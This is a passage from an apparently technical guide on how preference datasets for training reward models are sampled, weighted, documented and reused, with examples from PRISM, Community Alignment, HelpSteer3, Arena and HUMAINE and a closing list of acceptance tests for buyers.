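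The adjustment worked for offensive language. The researchers measured the average gap between the model's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of annotators who had called it offensive. With the unbalanced data, this gap grew as the two types became more different, but with the adjusted data it stayed about as small as with the representative data.

The models' accuracy on yes-or-no verdicts hardly differed between the four datasets. If a model predicts that 62% of people find something offensive when 70% do, its verdict is still "offensive", so the error doesn't lower its accuracy. Someone estimating a population's opinion needs the percentage, and could easily miss a serious bias by checking only accuracy.

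The results for hate speech were unclear, probably because only about 17% of the labels were positive. They looked better when the researchers used only tweets on which annotators were closely divided.

This is a favourable test, because group membership was the only cause of the differences between annotators and the researchers knew everyone's group. Real annotators differ within groups, and the recorded traits may have little to do with their judgements. Copying labels also adds no information. The adjusted dataset has 12 labels per tweet, but its effective sample size is 8, so standard errors that treat the copies as new people will be too small.

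### PRISM and Community Alignment

Two public datasets were designed to include a wider range of people than usual. One of them, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), has ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including UK and US samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Participants wrote their own prompts, saw answers from up to four of 21 language models, and rated each answer on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

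The model rankings changed with who took part. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa. No model suited most people, since even the most popular one in the US sample had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when it appeared with three others.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting small panels choose one model for everyone. Compared with panels of 100 representative Americans, panels of 100 white Americans tended to choose models that the population as a whole rated higher but non-white people rated lower. The average rating can therefore improve while a minority does worse.

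Participants in PRISM chose their own topics, so a difference between groups may reflect what they asked about rather than what they prefer. Older participants, for instance, talked more about elections and travel. Data collection was also adaptive after the first turn, when the system showed two answers from whichever model the participant had rated highest. Later turns therefore over-represent popular models and never compare one model with another, so someone comparing models should use only the first turn.

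Community Alignment is larger, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the dataset, is mainly concerned with the responses people choose between. If every response reflects the same values, comparisons from even a perfectly representative sample can't show that some people wanted something else.

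They found that this happens often. They asked 21 language models everyday questions and classified the answers on two scales from the World Values Survey: traditional versus secular values, and concern for security versus self-expression. Almost all the English-language answers were secular and favoured self-expression. When a model wrote four answers independently, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional one. When the researchers asked it to write four answers together that represented diverse values, 60% did.

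Community Alignment uses the second approach. In the first turn of each conversation, Llama 3.3 70B wrote three deliberately varied answers and one normal answer. In later turns, all four were deliberately varied. The variety makes disagreement easier to see, but the answers aren't a sample of what people would get in ordinary use, so the share of people who chose a certain kind of answer depends partly on which answers they were offered.

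If 60% of people want a secular answer and 40% a traditional one, a menu with two equally good secular answers and one traditional answer can split the secular vote 30–30, so the traditional answer gets the most votes. Zhang and colleagues faced a related problem in a separate survey, where the normal Llama answer often duplicated one of the varied ones. The normal answer's share of choices ranged from 35% in India to 61% in the US. Counting those choices shifted the results towards self-expression, so the researchers excluded them from the main analysis.

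Finding representative people was also difficult. The researchers wanted annotators who matched each country's users of generative AI rather than all adults. People over 55 struggled with the software and sometimes needed help by video call, 69% of the Indian annotators were men, and everyone had to know some English. After a second round of recruitment, the researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but not education. The subset is within ten percentage points of the targets for those three traits, and mostly within five. The researchers warn against treating it as fully representative.

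Their separate survey is closer to an opinion poll. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the five countries, in samples nationally representative on education and region as well as age and gender. Each person judged 20 prompts, assigned at random from a list of 60.

| Data | Most useful for | Main limit for population estimates |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Studying what different people ask and how they rate real models' answers | Small national samples, and people chose their own prompts |
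| Community Alignment | Studying disagreement, especially on the 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged | Not balanced on education, and answers chosen to differ |
| YouGov survey | Estimating national shares for a fixed set of questions | Only 60 prompts, each with a fixed menu of four answers |

The YouGov survey has about 1,000 people per prompt in each country, enough to estimate the share who chose a given answer to within about three percentage points. The other two can't provide such an estimate for a whole country. A user could weight them further, by education for example, but would have to assume that people who label data online have the same preferences as others of their age and education.

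### When to run a new survey

A new random survey is often the right way to estimate what share of a population prefers something. It is the only good way if an important group gave no labels, or if the collector chose annotators for their views and didn't save each person's probability of being chosen. It is also the only good way if people volunteered and an error of a few points would change the conclusion. In the two-group example, the conclusion might hold despite some bias if the result were 40%, but not if it were 49%.

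Such a survey can be fairly small. A random sample of 1,000 people estimates a share to within about three percentage points, and a sample of 400 to within five. The number of prompts also limits precision. If the share who prefer cautious answers varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, a survey with 25 randomly chosen prompts has a standard error of at least 4 points, no matter how many people answer. With 400 prompts, that minimum falls to 1 point. Spreading the answers over many prompts is therefore better than asking everyone about the same few.

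Each pair of responses should come from the systems the claim is about and be shown in random order, and people should be able to say they have no preference. Asking for ratings as well as choices would help, because direct comparisons tend to favour answers that sound assertive, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*.

A new survey can also be wrong. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys against vaccination records and found a median error of 9.8 points among adults under 60. Many people invited to a survey don't reply, and those who do may differ from the rest. It helps to add a few questions whose true answers are known from official statistics. A large error on those questions is a clear warning, though a small one doesn't guarantee that the answers about preferences are accurate.

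The old dataset can still help in planning the new survey, for instance by showing which topics divide people most. If the survey then asks more questions about those topics, its answers will need weights too. If the old and new results are combined, the new survey should count for far more than its size suggests. In the earlier example with a ρ of 0.001, 100,000 volunteers should get about as much weight as 400 randomly chosen people, and less if ρ might be larger.

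## Collecting and documenting data for later reuse

A collector can make later corrections much easier by sampling some comparisons at random and saving a few extra details with each label, such as the probability of selecting that comparison. Both need planning, because nobody can reconstruct a lost selection probability with certainty or draw a random sample from candidates that no longer exist.

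### How much to sample at random

Take a budget of 10,000 labels. The collector reserves 1,000 for comparisons drawn uniformly at random from the pool and leaves 9,000 to the selection rule. If opinion is about evenly divided, the random labels give the share who prefer one kind of response to within 1.96 × √(0.25/1,000), or about 3 percentage points. The margin is wider for a subgroup, and also when the same people give many labels:

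| | Labels | All from different people | 20 labels per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reserve | 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±5.3 points |
| A group that is a tenth of the sample | 100 | ±9.8 points | ±16.7 points |

The last column assumes a correlation of 0.1 between two labels from the same person. Someone who likes short responses will keep choosing them, so 20 labels from one person are less informative than 20 from different people. The variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, and the margin by the square root of that. Spreading the reserve over 500 people with two labels each would reduce the overall margin to about 3.3 points.

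If the small group matters, the collector can oversample it. With 400 of the 1,000 labels from that group, its margin of error falls to 4.9 points. The overall margin rises only to 3.6 points after weighting, again assuming that each label comes from a different person.

The reserve lowers the first reward model's accuracy only slightly. If the collector keeps it entirely for testing, the model trains on 9,000 labels instead of 10,000. If the model's shortfall from the best achievable accuracy is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, a shortfall of 4 percentage points would grow to about 4.2.

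The collector loses even less training value if they add the reserve to the training data once testing is over. Melo and colleagues' selection method needed about a third fewer labels than random selection. At that rate, 1,000 random labels are worth about 667 selected ones, so the whole budget is worth about 9,667 selected labels. The loss also depends on which rule would otherwise have chosen those comparisons. In Melikidze and colleagues' main comparison, random pairs trained a worse reward model than the two gap-seeking rules but a better one than double Thompson sampling.

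The margin depends on the number of random labels, not their share of the budget. A project with 100,000 labels could reserve 2,000 and still get a narrower margin than the smaller project gets from its 1,000.

### A floor in every draw or a separate random set

A collector can also build randomness into the selection rule, so that every candidate always has some chance of selection. Sargent and colleagues give a formula for this:

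selection probability = floor + (1 − number of options × floor) × the rule's own probability

Suppose a leaderboard has ten models, and so 45 pairs. To make a tenth of all draws uniform, the collector sets each pair's minimum probability at 0.1/45, or 0.22%. A pair that the adaptive rule would pick 20% of the time is then picked 18.2% of the time. A pair that the rule would never pick still has a 0.22% chance, which gives it about 22 votes out of 10,000.

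This floor also caps each comparison's weight at 10 relative to equal sampling, so the 10,000 weighted labels have an effective sample size of at least about 1,000, however unevenly the rule picks candidates. The effective sample size is usually larger. For example, it is about 1,900 if the rule spreads its draws evenly over half the candidates. If the rule always takes the top candidate, nearly all the weight falls on the random tenth, and the other 9,000 labels add almost nothing to a weighted estimate. This is a good reason to replace a deterministic rule with random draws that favour highly rated candidates.

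A separate random set is simpler to reuse because it needs no weights. It can also come from a different pool, such as prompts from the product that the reward model will serve. However, collecting the set only in the first week is risky. Lambert expects teams to discard a larger share of early batches because of quality problems, and the random set could be discarded with them.

The best arrangement for most projects is probably to make a tenth of every batch random and mark those rows. Two details matter:

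- The collector should draw the random comparisons before the rule runs. Otherwise, the rule removes its favourites and the "random" sample comes from what is left. If the rule then picks a comparison that is already in the random set, one label can serve both purposes.
- Annotators for the random comparisons should also be assigned at random. A random set of prompts labelled only by the annotators rated most reliable is still a skewed sample of opinion.

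### Repeated labels and selector updates

Giving every comparison to three people would cut the number of comparisons from 10,000 to about 3,300. An alternative that needs fewer extra labels is to pick 100 of the random comparisons at random and collect four more labels for each. These 400 labels come from the adaptive part of the budget, so the margins of error above don't change. They can be used to estimate how often two annotators agree, with a margin of error of at most ten percentage points.

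The extra labels should come from different groups and, if there are several vendors, from different vendors. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 comparisons in which each type of task went to only one vendor. Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, scientific and coding prompts, and a company called Translated supplied those for other languages. Scale AI's annotators tended to call one response clearly better, while Translated's more often saw little difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. We can't tell from the labels which explanation is right, because no comparison went to both vendors.

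Updating the selector once a week is a reasonable default, mainly because vendors deliver in weekly batches. A six-week project would then have about 1,400 adaptive labels per batch. More frequent updates reduce near-duplicates, but each update creates another selector version to store and another set of probabilities to record.

It also helps to stop updating the selector for the last batch or two, unless the reward model is still clearly improving. Sargent and colleagues' confidence intervals rely on the assumption that the selection probabilities eventually settle, which is hard to check if the selector changes until the final day.

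### What to save with each label

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Candidate pool | Batch 4, with all 12,000 candidate pairs |
| Selection probability | 0.8% for the pair, 2% for the annotator; adaptive draw |
| Rule and selector version | Thompson sampling, settings file 2, selector saved on 12 May |
| Time | Selected 13 May, answered 15 May |
| Response sources | Both models' names and versions, their settings, and which answer was on the left |
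| Annotator | Person 0417, aged 35–54, vendor B |
| Answer | "Both are bad" |
| Later changes | Removed on 3 June by the speed filter |

The dataset should also have a row for each question an annotator declines to answer. If some annotators skip every question about religion, a file with only completed labels will make those questions look rarer than they were, and the annotators who answered may hold different views from those who skipped.

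The collector should store the original answers before any cleaning. Wang and colleagues got three to five labels per comparison and kept the three that agreed most. Suppose five annotators give scores of −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2, where negative numbers favour the first response. The three kept are 1, 2 and 2, so the comparison looks unanimous although two of the five annotators preferred the first response.

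Wang and colleagues also dropped any comparison for which at least one annotator judged neither response valid. If each annotator has an independent 5% chance of doing so, this removes 14% of comparisons with three annotators and 23% of those with five. Such filtering may well help a reward model, but it also raises measured agreement. They attribute their high agreement score of 0.89, where 1 is perfect, partly to this filtering.

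Arena's data show why the order and session of votes matter. LMArena (2025) released about 140,000 conversations, in which around 30% of the votes were follow-ups in the same session. After each vote, the site chooses two new models and gives both of them the winning answer as context, so an earlier vote changes the text that later models continue. Gemini models did worse in these follow-ups, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better. Because the release includes a session identifier and the order of votes, users of the data can analyse the first votes separately.

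Labels added by a program also need a version number. The share of Arena prompts tagged as "instruction following" fell sharply, largely because LMArena switched to a stricter tagging model. Someone who didn't know about the switch might conclude that visitors had changed what they asked for.

Keeping the original outcome also lets later users recode it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a converted version of the release, scores "both are bad" as 0, the same as a loss. An analyst who wants to treat it as a tie can go back to LMArena's file.

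### Why the labelled pairs are not enough

Suppose a dataset contains 300 coding comparisons selected from a larger pool. Each should have a weight of 2 if the pool had 600 coding comparisons and 100 if it had 30,000, but the released rows would be identical in both cases. Without the unselected candidates, a later user also can't tell whether a missing kind of comparison was never generated or never chosen.

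Storing the candidate responses takes little space. The pipeline of Melikidze and colleagues generates 30 responses to each of 60,000 prompts, or 1.8 million in total. At 1,695 characters each, the average in HelpSteer3, they would take up about 3 gigabytes as text.

Getting permission to release data can be harder than storing it. Wang and colleagues needed an agreement with Mistral to release responses from two of its models. Lambert warns that the default terms of data contracts often prohibit publication, so the collector should negotiate release rights before signing. If the unselected text has to stay private, the collector can still publish a table showing how many candidates there were, and how many were selected, for each combination of topic, length, source models and predicted gap. This table and the selection probability for each released row are enough for many corrections.

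### Protecting annotators

An annotator identifier lets later users count repeated labels, but it also links everything one person wrote. In Community Alignment, one annotator completed 249 conversations, and the instructions invited people to discuss topics such as work, religion, family and politics. Zhang and colleagues told annotators to leave out names, addresses and other identifying details. This helps, but someone might still recognise a person with an unusual job from a few of their prompts.

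Background information about annotators adds to the risk. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) introduced HUMAINE, which compares chatbots using paid participants in the US and UK. It groups people by country, age, ethnicity and politics, and these four traits alone make 96 possible combinations. A project with 1,000 annotators would average about ten people per combination, and some combinations would probably have only one or two.

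Several precautions keep most of the statistical value:

- Use a random number as the identifier. A scrambled email address is weaker, because anyone with a list of addresses could scramble them the same way and look for matches.
- Publish broad groups, and merge combinations with fewer than about ten people.
- Replace exact times with the batch and the order of answers in the public version.
- Keep finer details in a separate file for approved researchers, or run their analyses for them.
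- Search prompts and written explanations for personal details, and report how many rows this changed or removed, since deletion is also a form of selection.

Before starting, each annotator should agree to the planned release and to what will happen to their labels if the collector later removes that annotator from the project.

### What public datasets disclose

General documentation standards cover part of this. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a template that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, includes a question about whether a sample was chosen deterministically or with specific probabilities. Adaptive collection needs an answer for each batch, because the probabilities change between batches. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in the same year, describe why the collector chose the texts and who annotated them. Neither template calls for a copy of the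 selector or a list of unselected candidates.

The table covers five public preference datasets from 2025 and 2026.

| Dataset | What the collectors disclose about selection | Main obstacle to reuse |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference | How they sampled prompts, the 17 response models and the filtering rules | Released labels leave out much of the disagreement |
| Arena 140K | Sessions, order of votes, ties and "both are bad" | Neither selection probabilities nor annotator identifiers are among the key fields |
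| Community Alignment | Instructions that generated the prompts and responses, collection dates, screening and annotators' backgrounds | Pre-written prompts favour topics that divide people |
| HUMAINE | Name of the adaptive rule, recruitment by group, and annotators' backgrounds | The description of the rule is too vague to calculate probabilities |
| ActiveUltraFeedback | Selection rules, response models and code | An AI judge supplied the labels |

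Neither NVIDIA's description of HelpSteer3 nor the description of HUMAINE votes in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) mentions a selection probability. NVIDIA lists the prompt's domain and language, the conversation, both responses, an overall score, and up to three individual scores with reasons. The paper lists the two models, the winner, and the annotator's background for each vote.

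HUMAINE shows that naming the method for choosing pairs can still leave the rule ambiguous. It uses TrueSkill, a rating system developed for games, to run a separate tournament for each of 22 demographic groups. Petrova and colleagues write that the algorithm selects the match-ups with the most uncertain outcomes, but also that returning participants received "randomly assigned" pairs. It is unclear whether the system drew pairs at random with unequal probabilities or always took the most uncertain one. The dataset has also grown from the 28 models in their analysis to 33 in a later count, so citations of its results should give the version.

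Community Alignment's documentation is unusually detailed, and even records the removal of more than 350 annotators who failed several quality checks. It also reveals a skew in the prompts that readers could not detect from the data rows alone. Zhang and colleagues chose topics for the 1,146 pre-written prompts partly because an earlier survey had found the most varied preferences on those topics. They also told the model that generated the prompts to avoid politics and physical health. The amount of disagreement on these prompts is therefore not an estimate of the amount in everyday use.

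Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The missing information would often have been easy to save, since a program that draws comparisons at random has to calculate the probability of drawing each one anyway.

### When the expense is not worth it

Many preference datasets are useful only briefly, because developers want comparisons of their current models' responses. Lambert thinks companies probably spend millions of dollars on preference data that never go into their final models. Reserving 10% of a $500,000 contract for later reuse costs $50,000, which is hard to justify when that reuse may never happen.

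A team with no plans for reuse can leave out the repeated labels, the detailed background questions and most of the reserve. It still needs a small random test set, because held-out adaptive data can make the worse reward model score higher. A test set of 300 comparisons has a margin of error of about 6 points, which is small enough to catch a serious failure. Unless privacy rules require deletion, it is also worth logging the probabilities and keeping the candidates, since both take few resources.

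A project can also save work by dropping adaptive selection. If a pilot with 1,000 randomly sampled and 1,000 adaptively selected labels shows no clear advantage for the selected ones, random sampling for the rest of the project avoids most of these complications. A pilot of this size could miss a small advantage, but that advantage might not be worth the extra work.

### Acceptance tests for a buyer or reviewer

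A buyer should run these tests on the first weekly batch, while the vendor can still fix problems. Lambert reports that data companies have repeatedly failed to deliver what they promised until customers threatened legal or financial action.

1. **Account for every assignment.** If the log contains 10,000 assigned comparisons and the release contains 9,200, the collector should be able to explain the other 800 as refusals, filtered labels or privacy deletions.
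2. **Replay 20 randomly chosen selections.** With the saved candidates, rule and selector, each recorded probability should come out the same. If a tenth of the records were wrong, 20 checks would find at least one error 88% of the time.
3. **Compare the random set with the pool.** If a topic makes up 10% of the candidates, a random set of 1,000 should usually contain between 81 and 119 comparisons on it. Response length and source models should match as well.
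4. **Add up the inverse probabilities.** Within each batch and topic, the total should be close to the number of candidates.
5. **Rebuild the final labels from the individual answers.** Then repeat the main analysis with the filtered answers restored, to see whether the cleaning changed the result.
6. **Try to identify an annotator.** Someone outside the project should search the text for personal details and count the people in each combination of traits.
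7. **Read the licence.** It should cover the unselected candidates, the selector and any later release, as well as the labelled pairs.

If a dataset fails the replay but its random set is sound, the buyer can still train on all the data and use only the random set for estimates. If the random set fails too, the buyer should pay for the labels only as training data and budget for a new test set.
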